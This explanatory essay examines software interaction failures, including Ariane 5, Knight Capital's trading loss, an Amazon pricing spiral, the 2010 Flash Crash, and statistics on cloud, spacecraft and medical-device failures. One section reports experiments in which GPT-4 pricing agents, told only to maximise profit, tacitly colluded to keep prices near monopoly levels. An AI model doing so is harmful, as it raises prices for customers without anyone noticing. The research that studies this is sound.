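The board concluded that "specification and design errors in the software" had caused the loss. Le Lann disputes the word "software". He argues that the conversion procedure was correct but the space for its result was too small, and that the right size depended on how fast the rocket flew, which programmers could not be expected to know. He adds that the flight would have failed in the same way if engineers had built the conversion into a chip with the same 16-bit limit. He blames system engineering, the work of dividing a rocket into parts and specifying what each must do. In a later article, *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, he writes that the flight had tested a fictitious rocket, one with Ariane 5's technology and Ariane 4's need for alignment after lift-off.

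On either account, the inertial units met their specification, which required them to stop on any exception and did not require them to cope with Ariane 5's trajectory. The loss was therefore an interaction accident, like that of the Mars Polar Lander, even though the units stopped providing guidance. The main computer's misreading of the diagnostic data does not change this classification, because the board judged that the mission was already lost once the second unit stopped.

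ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) announced three simple corrections. Engineers would switch off the alignment routine after lift-off, stop the processor from shutting down when it detected a fault, and test the units with real trajectories.

### Eight servers and one flag

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes Knight's loss in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's routing program, SMARS, received "parent" orders from the rest of the trading system and filled each one by sending smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues.

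SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg. A counter added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped Power Peg when the order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter earlier in the program so that another application could use it, and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was filled, but this did no harm as long as nobody ran it.

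In July 2012, Knight prepared for a new programme for retail orders at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had switched Power Peg on, so setting the flag to "yes" would now start the new code. Knight installed the update in stages from 27 July, but a technician did not copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers. No rule required a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed that the server had been missed.

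When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders had been filled but did not pass this on to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades, or roughly 19,000 per order. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, and these positions cost it more than $460 million. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up over half the volume while the price moved by more than 10%.

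Knight's staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which is a common way to stop trouble after an update. But incoming orders still carried the reused flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too.

Knight had several safeguards, but they were not connected to anything that could stop the orders. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not block further orders. The main risk monitor did not generate automatic alerts or display the limits, so the people watching it had to know them.

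The SEC says a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the loss. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) warns against treating the SEC's order as an accident investigation. The SEC wrote the order to list the rules Knight had broken, and it does not explain why the engineers' choices made sense to them at the time. Aviation has a separate body to investigate accidents, but electronic trading had none. Knight also agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The order is specific about the flag, the counter and the missed server, so it is probably a good guide to what the software did, though a weaker guide to why people left the code there.

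Two parts of Knight's system were plainly faulty. Power Peg no longer stopped once an order was filled, and the eighth server had the wrong version of the router. But Power Peg's fault had been harmless for seven years, and if the counter had still worked, the eighth server would probably have filled its orders by an outdated method and then stopped. Both faults and the reused flag were needed to cause the loss, so this was an interaction accident that began with component failures, like Three Mile Island.

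### What both owners took for granted

The Ariane engineers assumed that the horizontal bias would stay below 32,767 while the alignment routine ran. Knight assumed that nobody would switch Power Peg on, so it didn't matter whether it worked. Both assumptions were true for years and became false because something else changed. Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory, and Knight gave a flag a new meaning. The code that did the damage was old, so a review limited to what was new could easily miss it. (The Mars Climate Orbiter, lost in 1999 because two programs used different units of force, differs in that its programs had disagreed from the start.)

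A good record in the old conditions was therefore weak evidence about the new ones. Ariane 4's flights showed that the inertial unit worked at Ariane 4's speeds, and Power Peg's years without incident showed only that nobody had used it. The Therac-20's record was similarly misleading about the Therac-25. Exposure should be measured separately for each set of conditions, because adding Ariane 4's flights to Ariane 5's would make the inertial unit's failure rate look low, although it failed on its first flight under the new conditions.

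Neither system needed the code that caused the loss. The Ariane board recommended that no software function run in flight unless it is needed. But removing unused code can also go wrong. Knight's update was supposed to remove Power Peg, and the accident happened because the removal was incomplete.

### Would a written contract have saved Ariane 5?

If an unstated assumption caused the loss, stating it might have prevented it. In *Design by Contract*, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) called the accident a "reuse specification error". In their method, programmers give each routine computer-checkable preconditions, which its input must satisfy, and postconditions, which the routine then guarantees. For Ariane, they proposed a precondition that the horizontal bias must not exceed a stated maximum. They thought this would "probably" have prevented the crash, chiefly because reviewers would have checked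 every use of the routine against it. Meyer had created Eiffel, a programming language with built-in support for the method.

Garlington (1997), who wrote flight-control software at Lockheed Martin, disagreed in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*. He pointed out that the proposed precondition was wrong. It treated the horizontal bias as an integer, but the failure occurred while the unit was converting the value to an integer, before the check would have run. It also accepted any negative number, including those too low for 16 bits. Even with a correct precondition, the unit's supplier could not have compared the limit with Ariane 5's trajectory, because the project had left the trajectory out of the specification. Tests without that trajectory would not have violated the precondition either. Garlington thought a full system test would have found the fault without any contracts.

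Leaving the check on during the flight would probably not have helped, because a violated precondition raises an exception, and the unit had to shut down on any exception. Jézéquel and Meyer also expected that the limits on processor time would rule out leaving the check on.

Robert Dewar, an advocate of Ada, which the unit's software was written in, objected that almost any extra care at that point would have avoided the crash, so the case gave little reason to prefer one language over another. In the same exchange, Jézéquel replied to the critics that contracts were neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, but that it was necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context.

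Garlington's case against "probably" is the stronger one, because a written limit is useful only if someone compares it with the new conditions, and the Ariane partners had agreed not to supply those conditions. But the board's findings support Jézéquel's narrower claim. Lions says that declaring the unit's operating limits should be mandatory for such equipment and would have revealed the mismatch with Ariane 5's trajectory.

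At Knight, a postcondition requiring that Power Peg never trade more than the parent order could have exposed the misplaced counter in 2005, if anyone had run the code. It is harder to write a contract that would catch the missed server. All eight servers had to process the flag the same way, which depended on how staff installed the software, so that condition would not appear in any single routine's contract.

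## Programs that react to one another: the $23.7 million book and the stock market

The Therac-25, Amazon's database, Ariane 5 and Knight's trading system each had a single company or project responsible for all the interacting parts, so somebody could in principle have specified and tested those parts together. Programs with different owners also interact, sometimes only through a public price. Nobody is responsible for the combination, and the owners may not know what each other's programs do. If each program responds to the other's last action, the responses can build on each other.

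### Two sensible pricing rules

In April 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's out-of-print classic on developmental biology. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54. There were two new copies, one priced at $1,730,045.91 and the other, according to *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011), at $2,198,177.95. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how Eisen followed the prices and worked out the rules behind them.

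Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper. Eisen's best guess is that bordeebook did not own the book. It would have relied on its many good ratings to attract a buyer and then bought profnath's copy to fill the order, so it had to charge more than profnath.

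If bordeebook's price is p at the start of a cycle, profnath sets its price to 0.9983p, and bordeebook then raises its own to 1.270589 × 0.9983p, or about 1.2684p. Each daily cycle therefore raises both prices by 27%, and they double in just under three days. Starting from $2,198,177.95, two cycles bring the more expensive copy to $3,536,675, within a dollar of the price Eisen saw. Eisen watched the listings from 8 to 18 April, according to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), which is long enough for ten cycles. Ten cycles multiply the starting price by 10.781, to about $23,698,697. The actual peak was $23,698,655.93, about $41 lower.

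The same calculation works for any two rules of this kind. If one seller charges a times the other's price, and the other charges b times the first's, a starting price p becomes p × (ab)ⁿ after n cycles. Prices fall towards zero if ab is less than 1, stay the same if it equals 1, and grow without limit if it is more than 1. Because profnath charged 0.9983 times bordeebook's price, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17% would have made prices grow without limit. If both sellers had charged 0.9983 times the other's price, prices would have fallen slowly, halving about every 204 cycles.

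Neither rule was faulty on its own. A fixed markup over a supplier's price is ordinary retail practice, and so is undercutting a rival slightly. Each rule gives a stable price if the other seller's price is stable. But neither program had an upper limit, or what Eisen calls a "sanity check". A limit in either program would have capped both prices. If profnath's price had been limited to $200, bordeebook's would have stopped at $254.12.

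On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. If the spiral had originally started from that level, it would have run for about 41 days before Eisen's laboratory noticed it. The reset apparently didn't remove the cause. Anderson (2011) reports in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* that the price was back up to $237.19 by 23 April, although it was rising more slowly than before.

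Eisen mentions no sale at these prices, so the book's pricing was an interaction failure but not an interaction accident. The sellers' programs were also loosely coupled, because the prices changed about once a day and either seller could have corrected them at any time. Stock markets connect programs that react in thousandths of a second and trade with real money.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

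On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell about 900 points in less than five minutes and regained most of the loss within the next 15. At its lowest it was down almost 9% on the day. The official account is a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length.

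The market was already volatile that day, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500 share index. The company set the program to sell an amount equal to 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time.

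A volume target works if high volume means many people want to buy. That afternoon, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold a position for long. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200, according to the official report, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The report calls this a "hot potato" effect. Under the 9% rule, those trades alone would have justified selling about 2,400 more contracts, twelve times what the high-frequency traders had added to their holdings.

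By 2:45:28, orders to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and soon began to recover. The safeguard worked by briefly loosening the coupling between the programs, though Perrow warns that precautions can also cause accidents.

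The pause did not protect individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. Many came from ordinary investors whose standing instructions to sell took effect as prices fell. The exchanges later cancelled some of the trades.

Nanex, a market-data company, disputes the official account. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) summarises its alternative, in which delays in the data feeds and a flood of price quotes created the feedback, combined with bad news from Greece. Nanex also reported that the fund's program only offered contracts for others to buy, without forcing the price down, and did most of its selling after the low point. The official figures partly support Nanex on timing, since the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and had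 just over half still to sell. But 35,000 contracts is a lot to sell in 13 minutes, given that the traders who normally bridge the gap between buyers and sellers never held more than 6,000 between them over the four days that Kirilenko and colleagues studied. They also cite a later study by Menkveld and Yueshen that contradicts Nanex on the type of order. It found that half of the program's sell orders were market orders, which accept whatever price is available.

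Kirilenko and colleagues used CFTC records that identified the account behind every trade. They found that the high-frequency traders' buying and selling followed price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three days before. This suggests that their programs were working as usual in a market with far fewer buyers, rather than malfunctioning. The finding doesn't independently support the official report, though, because the report relied partly on an early version of this study and all four authors had worked for the CFTC.

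On either account, the crash was an interaction accident. The fund's program followed its instructions, and in Nanex's account the delays mattered because other programs acted on the late data. The crash is much harder to reconstruct than the fly book's price because thousands of programs and people took part. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* recounts that when the market for US government bonds had a similar crash on 15 October 2014, the official investigation could not identify "a clear, single cause".

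### Price jumps too fast for people

Smaller crashes are far more common. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched American share prices for sudden rises and falls. They found 18,520 cases in which a share's price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%, all in less than 1.5 seconds. The data covered January 2006 to February 2011, according to Gizmodo's *A New Digital World Is Emerging That's Too Fast for Us*, so there were about 14 cases per trading day across the market.

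Johnson and colleagues argue that the shortest events belong to an "all-machine phase" of trading. The sizes of events longer than a second follow a power law, as price movements over longer periods do. The power law stops fitting when crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950 milliseconds are included. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice that her king is in checkmate, so people probably can't influence the price within that time.

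Their explanation is that traders crowd into the same strategies. In their model, each trader looks at the last m price movements and uses whichever of its strategies has worked best recently. The market has 2^(m+1) different strategies. Fast programs have to be simple and use little history, so m is small. If m is 3, there are only 16 strategies, and 160 traders would average ten to a strategy. As with the fly book, no program in the model is faulty, but traders that share a strategy buy or sell at the same moment without coordinating. The typical price swing then grows in proportion to the number of traders, whereas without crowding it grows roughly with the square root. Four times as many traders would make the swings four times as large instead of twice as large.

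Golub and colleagues found a simpler cause for most of these events. They examined 5,140 of them from four turbulent months and traced 67.85% to intermarket sweep orders, which let a trader trade immediately on one exchange without searching the others for a better price. US rules require the trader to honour only the best price quoted on each of the other exchanges. A large order can therefore use up the good offers on one exchange and continue at much worse prices, while better offers remain further down the lists on other exchanges. This happened on 23 March 2012, when the exchange operator BATS first sold its own shares to the public. A series of these orders took the price from $15.25 to $0.0002 within 1.5 seconds, and BATS withdrew the shares.

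Johnson and colleagues had argued against a regulatory cause because spikes were as common as crashes, and a rule aimed at crashes would not produce both. That argument doesn't count against sweep orders as a cause, since they can buy as well as sell. Golub and colleagues' sample contained slightly more spikes than crashes.

Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, reached a similar result with data from 2007 and 2008. In about 60% of events, one large order, which a human trader could have placed, moved the price by at least 0.5%. Their records were accurate only to the second, which made it harder to separate one large order from many small ones. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, used much finer records from 2014 and 2021 and again found that a single large jump in the quoted price was common. They conclude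 that the main cause is a brief shortage of offers, which can arise when traders of any kind cancel their orders.

For both studies, the counts below include events lasting up to two seconds, so their rates can be compared. The last column gives events per share per year.

| Study | Period | Shares | Events | Events per share per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | 2007–08 | 478 | 5,529 | 5.8 |
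| Henrichs and colleagues | 2014 | 100 | 585 | 5.9 |
| Henrichs and colleagues | 2021 | 100 | 1,564 | 15.6 |

The rate in 2014 was about the same as during the financial crisis, and much higher in 2021. However, 444 of the 2021 events happened in American Airlines shares on a single day, when traders who had bet against the shares rushed to buy them back. Without those events, the 2021 rate is about 11. The studies also covered different sets of shares.

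These figures are closer to a baseline rate than any for the earlier cases, but they include events other than programs reacting to one another. If the critics' shares of 60% to 68% hold for all 18,520 of Johnson's events, such reactions might explain the remaining 6,000 to 7,400 or so. The other events may still be a different kind of interaction failure, in which a valid order reached a thin market under rules that protected only the best price. Most of the events did little damage. In Braun and colleagues' sample, the average jump was about 1.5%, and a quarter of the events had almost reversed after one more trade.

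### Programs that learn what to charge

Economists have studied the same kind of interaction with learned components. They usually model it as repeated Bertrand competition, in which firms set prices at the same time, customers choose, and the firms see the results before setting prices again. Competition should keep prices down because each firm gains customers by undercutting the other. In the best-known experiment, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) had programs set prices using Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run profit from each possible price by trial and error. Without being told to cooperate, the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. If one program cut its price, the other responded with low prices for several periods before gradually returning to high ones, which made undercutting unprofitable.

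The Q-learning programs needed very long training, and a competitor could easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether any firm would use them. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) repeated the experiment with language models, which need no such training. Two firms each had a GPT-4 agent. In each of 300 periods, the agent received the recent prices, its own sales and profits, and its own earlier notes, and then set a price. It was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or of the competitor being a program.

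Under the demand formula that Fish and colleagues used, with a production cost of 1, two competing firms would each charge about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92. The researchers compared two sets of instructions, and prices ended above the competitive level under both. The first set repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The second included the fact that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. The first set led to significantly higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's, although agents given that set also answered, when asked, that a lower price sells more.

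One possible reason appears in the agents' notes, where 221 of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The main result also held with the newer GPT-5.2.

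Language models can also limit competition by dividing a market between them, as agents did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) when they chose how much of several goods to produce.

Learned programs do not always push prices up. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a harsher market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. They first paired seven standard learning programs in all 28 possible combinations. After ten million periods, prices were close to cost in 25 of them. The clearest exception was the pairing of two copies of UCB, a method that chooses the price with the highest optimistic estimate of profit. This pair kept prices near the maximum allowed.

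Language models produced both outcomes in this market, depending on how the researchers connected them. Agents playing each other kept prices high when they saw the full history, including the rival's prices, and set one price each period. Prices moved towards the competitive level when the agents instead received a summary of their own profits every 25 periods and replied with a set of probabilities for different prices. Against a simple program that always undercut, language models learned to keep their own price high so that the program's price stayed high too. Profnath's rule would have been vulnerable to the same tactic.

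These experiments don't measure the marginal increase directly, because the benchmark programs also learned, but they do show that its sign can depend on the interface. Learning from profit should also prevent the fly book's failure, since a seller that tracks its profits would find that a price of a million dollars brings no sales. In Fish and colleagues' market, a monopolist's price is only about 31% above the competitive one. The harm there is smaller but harder to notice, and the sellers have no reason to correct it, because customers pay the higher prices.

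There is less evidence from real markets. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools. They also cite a 2026 study by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang, which found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Better pricing by each firm could explain that without any interaction between programs.

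### Calculating the outcome or running it

Anyone who knew the two pricing rules for the fly book could have predicted the spiral with one multiplication. When programs follow fixed rules, the outcome follows from those rules and the starting conditions, but predicting it is not always so easy. On 6 May 2010, nobody had all the rules that were operating, and people were trading as well.

With learned pricing programs, the outcome usually has to be found by running them together. Fish and colleagues could read every word of their programs' instructions, but the instructions did not show what price two agents would settle on. Some learning methods are an exception. A program has no swap regret if, over a long run, replacing every use of one price with another would not have earned it noticeably more. Bichler and colleagues cite a proof that two such programs, in a market where the cheapest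 seller gets all the sales, end up with average profits of at most one price step above cost. A weaker guarantee, that no single fixed price would have earned more, still allows high prices.

No comparable proof covers language models, so a seller has to rely on trials, and each trial covers only the combination that was run. Adding an eighth learning program to Bichler and colleagues' 28 pairings would have created eight more. Each change to a language model's instructions, the history it is given or how often it sets a price creates another set of pairings, and a seller normally doesn't know which settings a competitor has chosen.

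## How often conventional software fails through interaction

Famous accidents are a poor guide to how often interaction failures happen, because people write about them for being unusual. To measure frequency, researchers have to collect failures without selecting them by cause and count how many came from interactions. They have done this for cloud services, spacecraft and medical devices. Nearly all their results are shares of recorded failures, not rates, and each group defined an interaction differently.

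### Mismatches between cloud systems

*Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) counted cross-system interaction failures. In these failures, one system requests a service from another, and the request goes wrong because the two systems make different assumptions, even though each is correct by its own specification.

That is close to the test for an interaction failure, but narrower. Tang and colleagues excluded cases where one system failed and another did not handle the failure, which they call dependency failures. They also excluded conflicts between a program and its libraries, and competition for the same hardware. The Therac-25's race between tasks would not qualify, because the tasks belonged to a single program.

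The researchers sampled public reports of 20 recent incidents each from Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and added all 15 incident summaries that AWS had published. They judged that 11 of the 55 incidents, or 20%, were cross-system interaction failures. These 11 lasted from 10 minutes to 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and eight of them also disrupted other services.

In one of the 11, a monitor at Google that was no longer registered reported that the company's User-ID service was using 0 resources. The quota system treated the 0 as the expected load and cut the service's quota. The resulting outage affected YouTube and Gmail. It was reasonable for an unregistered monitor to output 0, and for the quota system to cut the quota of a service that appeared idle.

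The 20% is imprecise because it is based on only 55 incidents. The standard error of a share s among n cases is √(s(1 − s)/n), which here is √(0.2 × 0.8/55), or 5.4 percentage points. Wilson's method, which suits small samples better, gives a 95% range of about 12% to 32%. This range does not allow for mistakes in classification, which Tang and colleagues had to base on their own judgement because the public reports gave so little detail. Only four of the 11 reports of interaction failures mentioned a code fix related to the interaction.

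Providers also tend to publish reports only on their most severe incidents. If interaction failures spread more easily than others, they will be overrepresented in those reports. Suppose a provider has 1,000 minor incidents, 50 of them from interactions, and 50 severe ones, 10 of them from interactions. Interactions then account for 20% of the severe incidents but under 6% of all incidents. The eight incidents that disrupted other services fit this explanation, but the evidence would be stronger with a count of how many of the other 44 also did.

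### What the 37% refers to

To study causes at the level of code, Tang and colleagues searched the public bug trackers of seven open-source systems that companies often run together. The systems include Spark and Flink for processing data, HDFS and Hive for storing it, and YARN for allocating computing resources. The search covered resolved problems of at least major severity that had occurred in real use and whose title or summary named two or more of the systems. It found 1,428, from which the researchers drew 360 at random. Two people independently classified each one. The sample contained 120 cross-system interaction failures, 26 dependency failures and 214 problems that did not cross between systems.

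Tang and colleagues give the share for open-source software as 37%, but 120 out of 360 reports is 33%. The 37% appears to come from an older set of bugs, from 2011 to 2014, that they checked for comparison. In that set, 39 of 105 reports qualified. Both sets contained only reports that already seemed to involve several systems, so neither figure is a share of all failures. If one serious bug in ten named two systems (another invented figure), 33% of those would be about 3% of all serious bugs.

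Many of the mismatches are mundane. HDFS gave compressed files a size of −1, and Spark rejected any file with a negative size, so jobs using compressed files failed. Flink requested computing capacity from YARN every half second and assumed YARN would respond within that time. When a large request took longer, Flink repeated the outstanding requests and added new ones, until thousands of requests overloaded YARN. This feedback loop was like the one behind the fly book's price but ran much faster.

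Of the 120 failures, 61 concerned data that one system passed to another, 39 concerned configuration and monitoring, and 20 (17%) concerned control, such as the allocation of resources. In the older collection, control accounted for 69% of the interaction failures. Part of that change comes from studying different systems, but Tang and colleagues also attribute it to newer systems storing data in a greater variety of ways. A baseline taken from one generation of software may therefore not apply to the next.

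In 89 of the 120 cases (74%), the failure appeared as a crash, a hang or a failed job. A test that ran the two systems together would usually expose such a fault, even if nobody knew the correct output. Only three of the 61 data failures produced wrong results, but such errors may be underreported because a wrong number is harder to notice than a crash.

Only 6% of Spark's integration tests, which check whether parts work together, ran Spark with the other systems it depends on. When the researchers tested Spark and Hive together, they found 15 new discrepancies, and developers acknowledged nine of them. The bug trackers evidently contain only some of the mismatches.

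### Severe incidents at Azure

Liu and colleagues (2019) studied every severe incident that software bugs caused at Azure between March and September 2018. Some never affected outside customers, so the data do not depend on which incidents Microsoft chose to publicise. The study covered 112 incidents, according to *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?*, a post on The Morning Paper, a blog that summarised computer science research.

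In 21% of the 112 incidents, parts of the system assumed different formats for the same data, and all but one of those incidents involved more than one process or machine. For example, a service that used to return an empty list when a search found nothing might start returning an error code instead, which would break the programs that use it. Timing faults caused another 13%, and many were races between machines over stored data, as in Amazon's outage.

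In this study, inconsistent data formats caused about 8% of Azure's severe incidents. Tang and colleagues cite it for a figure of 21%, but that is the share among incidents caused by software bugs, which were about 40% of the severe incidents. Adding all the timing faults raises the 8% to about 14%, although some of them may have occurred within a single program. The true share of interaction failures could also be higher, because 31% of the bugs involved error handling, and some of those probably arose between components.

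The Azure data come closer to giving a rate than Tang and colleagues' data do. If 21% of 112 incidents came from data formats, there were about 24 in roughly six months, or nearly one a week. That figure covers all of Azure, and converting it into failures per service-year would require the number of services. It also reflects Microsoft's use of tools, including a model checker and automatic fault injection, that remove many kinds of bug before release. A company without such tools would have more incidents and probably a different mix of them.

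### Errors in spacecraft software

Robyn Lutz (1993) examined 87 errors from Voyager and 122 from Galileo, two NASA spacecraft, that engineers found while testing the software and that had potentially significant or catastrophic effects. According to The Morning Paper's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), Lutz traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake that caused it, and then to the weakness in the development process that allowed the mistake.

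Functions that were present but did not meet their requirements were the largest category, making up 52% of the errors on Voyager and 47% on Galileo. The rest were missing operations, wrong values in conditions or limits, and faults at the interface with other components. Interface faults therefore made up less than 48% of the errors on Voyager and less than 53% on Galileo, and probably far less, since those shares also include two other categories.

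Lutz found that interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams rather than within them, often between software developers and systems engineers. In a later example, the partners on Ariane 5 agreed to leave the rocket's trajectory out of the inertial unit's specification.

Other counts also point to misunderstanding as the main source of errors, without isolating interactions. It Will Never Work in Theory's *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (2022) describes a 1991 study of about 700 errors in four commercial measuring and control products. The study identified four main ways errors arose. Two were misunderstandings of hardware or software interfaces, and two were misunderstandings of what the system or a module was supposed to do. NASA (2013) reviewed its spacecraft work and traced most of 130 root causes to an inadequate understanding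 of "a function or interface", not to coding errors. This count is less useful here because it combines the two, and an engineer who misunderstands a function can write a part that is faulty on its own.

In almost all software-related aerospace accidents, the software behaved as designed but the design was unsafe for the system as a whole, according to The Morning Paper's *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017). One plausible reason is that testing software against its specification catches places where the software departs from it, so the errors that remain are more often in the specification itself. If so, better component testing would raise the share of failures caused by interaction even as the total number fell.

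### Recalls of medical devices

Medical devices have a longer public record, because the FDA keeps a database of recalls. *Software Quality Lessons from Medical Device Failure Data* (Wallace and Kuhn, 1999) reports 2,792 recalls in fiscal years 1983 to 1991, of which 165 (6%) were related to software. Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2013) found 5,294 recalls from 2006 to 2011 and classed 1,210 (22.9%) as computer-related.

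The second figure includes faulty circuits, sensors and batteries. Software alone accounted for 778 recalls, or 14.7%, so the comparable increase is from 6% to about 15%. Alemzadeh and colleagues also cite a study that put the share at 33.4% for 1999 to 2005, but it apparently counted all recalls of devices that contained software, regardless of the cause.

Many more devices came to contain software over this period, so software's share of recalls could have risen even if each program had become more reliable. The share also depends on whether we count recalls or devices. Software caused 64% of the computer-related recalls between 2006 and 2011 but accounted for only 19% of the 12 million devices they covered.

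These shares cover software faults of every kind, and only Wallace and Kuhn break them down in enough detail to look for interactions. They identified the type of fault in 342 software recalls from 1983 to 1997 and attributed 2% to interfaces and 3% to timing. Another 43% fell into a broad "logic" category, which includes unexpected behaviour when two or more conditions occur at once. Many of these faults arose because developers misunderstood how functions would interact or did not realise that they would. The share of interaction failures could therefore be anywhere from a few per cent to nearly half.

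None of these failures caused a death or serious injury. The Therac-25 killed patients during the same years, so the data evidently exclude the most serious accidents. Tang and colleagues' sample has the opposite bias, because it consists mostly of severe incidents.

### How many conditions have to coincide

The accidents Perrow describes come from combinations that nobody anticipated. If such combinations usually involve many conditions, testers are unlikely to find them in advance. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) investigated how many conditions it takes to trigger a failure. The number is two, for example, if a microwave oven fails only when its power is on "High" and its timer is set to 20 minutes.

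Their main data were 329 error reports from a large NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, reports that a single condition triggered 67% of the failures, up to two triggered 93%, and up to three triggered 98%. Failures of a web server tended to need more conditions. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that one condition was enough for about 40% of its failures, up to two for about 70%, and up to three for almost 90%.

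Wallace and Kuhn could count the conditions behind the failure in 109 medical device recalls, and only three of those failures needed more than two. The most complex fault could occur when four conditions held: a pump had given a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, nobody had changed the pump's time setting, and the battery was charged. In all the software that Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo reviewed, no failure needed more than six conditions. NIST's later *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* says, slightly more cautiously, that "all or nearly all" failures involve one to six factors.

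This makes a large testing problem much smaller. A device with 20 inputs and 10 possible settings for each has 10²⁰ combinations. But there are only 190 pairs of inputs, each with 100 combinations of settings, for a total of 19,000. Each test sets all 20 inputs and so covers 190 of these. Covering all of them therefore takes at least 100 tests, and one existing tool does it in 180. For groups of four inputs, the total is 4,845 × 10,000, or 48,450,000. Each test covers 4,845 of them, so the minimum is 10,000 tests, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 would be enough in practice.

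A failure that requires only a few conditions can still involve several parts of a system. Kuhn and colleagues count the Ariane 5 failure as having a single condition, a horizontal velocity higher than Ariane 4's. That condition was enough because of how the conversion, the required shutdown and the identical backup worked together. They also describe how a zero in one database field caused a division by zero that crashed the USS Yorktown's local network and disabled the warship.

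The method is also less suited to faults that depend on the order of events, as Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge. Testing every pair of modes and energies on the Therac-25 would not have exposed the fault at Tyler, because it occurred only if the operator also corrected the mode within about 8 seconds. Interfaces may also be harder to test this way. In one study of the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, cited by Kuhn and colleagues, testing all pairs of inputs found over 80% of the bugs in two categories concerned with producing valid plans, but only about half of the bugs in the planning engine and the interfaces.

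Missing data may make the triggers look simpler than they are. The other 233 medical recalls did not have enough detail to count conditions, and many gave the cause only as a "software error". Faults with complicated triggers are harder to diagnose, so they may be more common in that group.

Even so, the finding weakens the idea that failures in use mostly need rare combinations. Kuhn and colleagues found that failures in products already on the market needed fewer conditions than failures in systems under development, although testing might be expected to remove the simple faults and leave the complicated ones. The comparison isn't clean, because some of the products were also smaller or simpler, but an inexpensive set of tests could have caught many of the medical failures.

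### From a share to a rate

The baseline rate of interaction failures is their share of all failures multiplied by the rate of all failures. Suppose a cloud service has one severe incident every two years (an invented figure). If 20% of severe incidents are interaction failures, the service will have one interaction failure every 10 years. The 12% to 32% range around Tang and colleagues' result gives a rate between one every 17 years and one every six.

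The overall failure rate is usually unknown, because companies rarely publish how many copies of a system are running and for how long. Ultrafast price jumps in stock trading are an exception, since researchers know how many stocks they followed and over what period.

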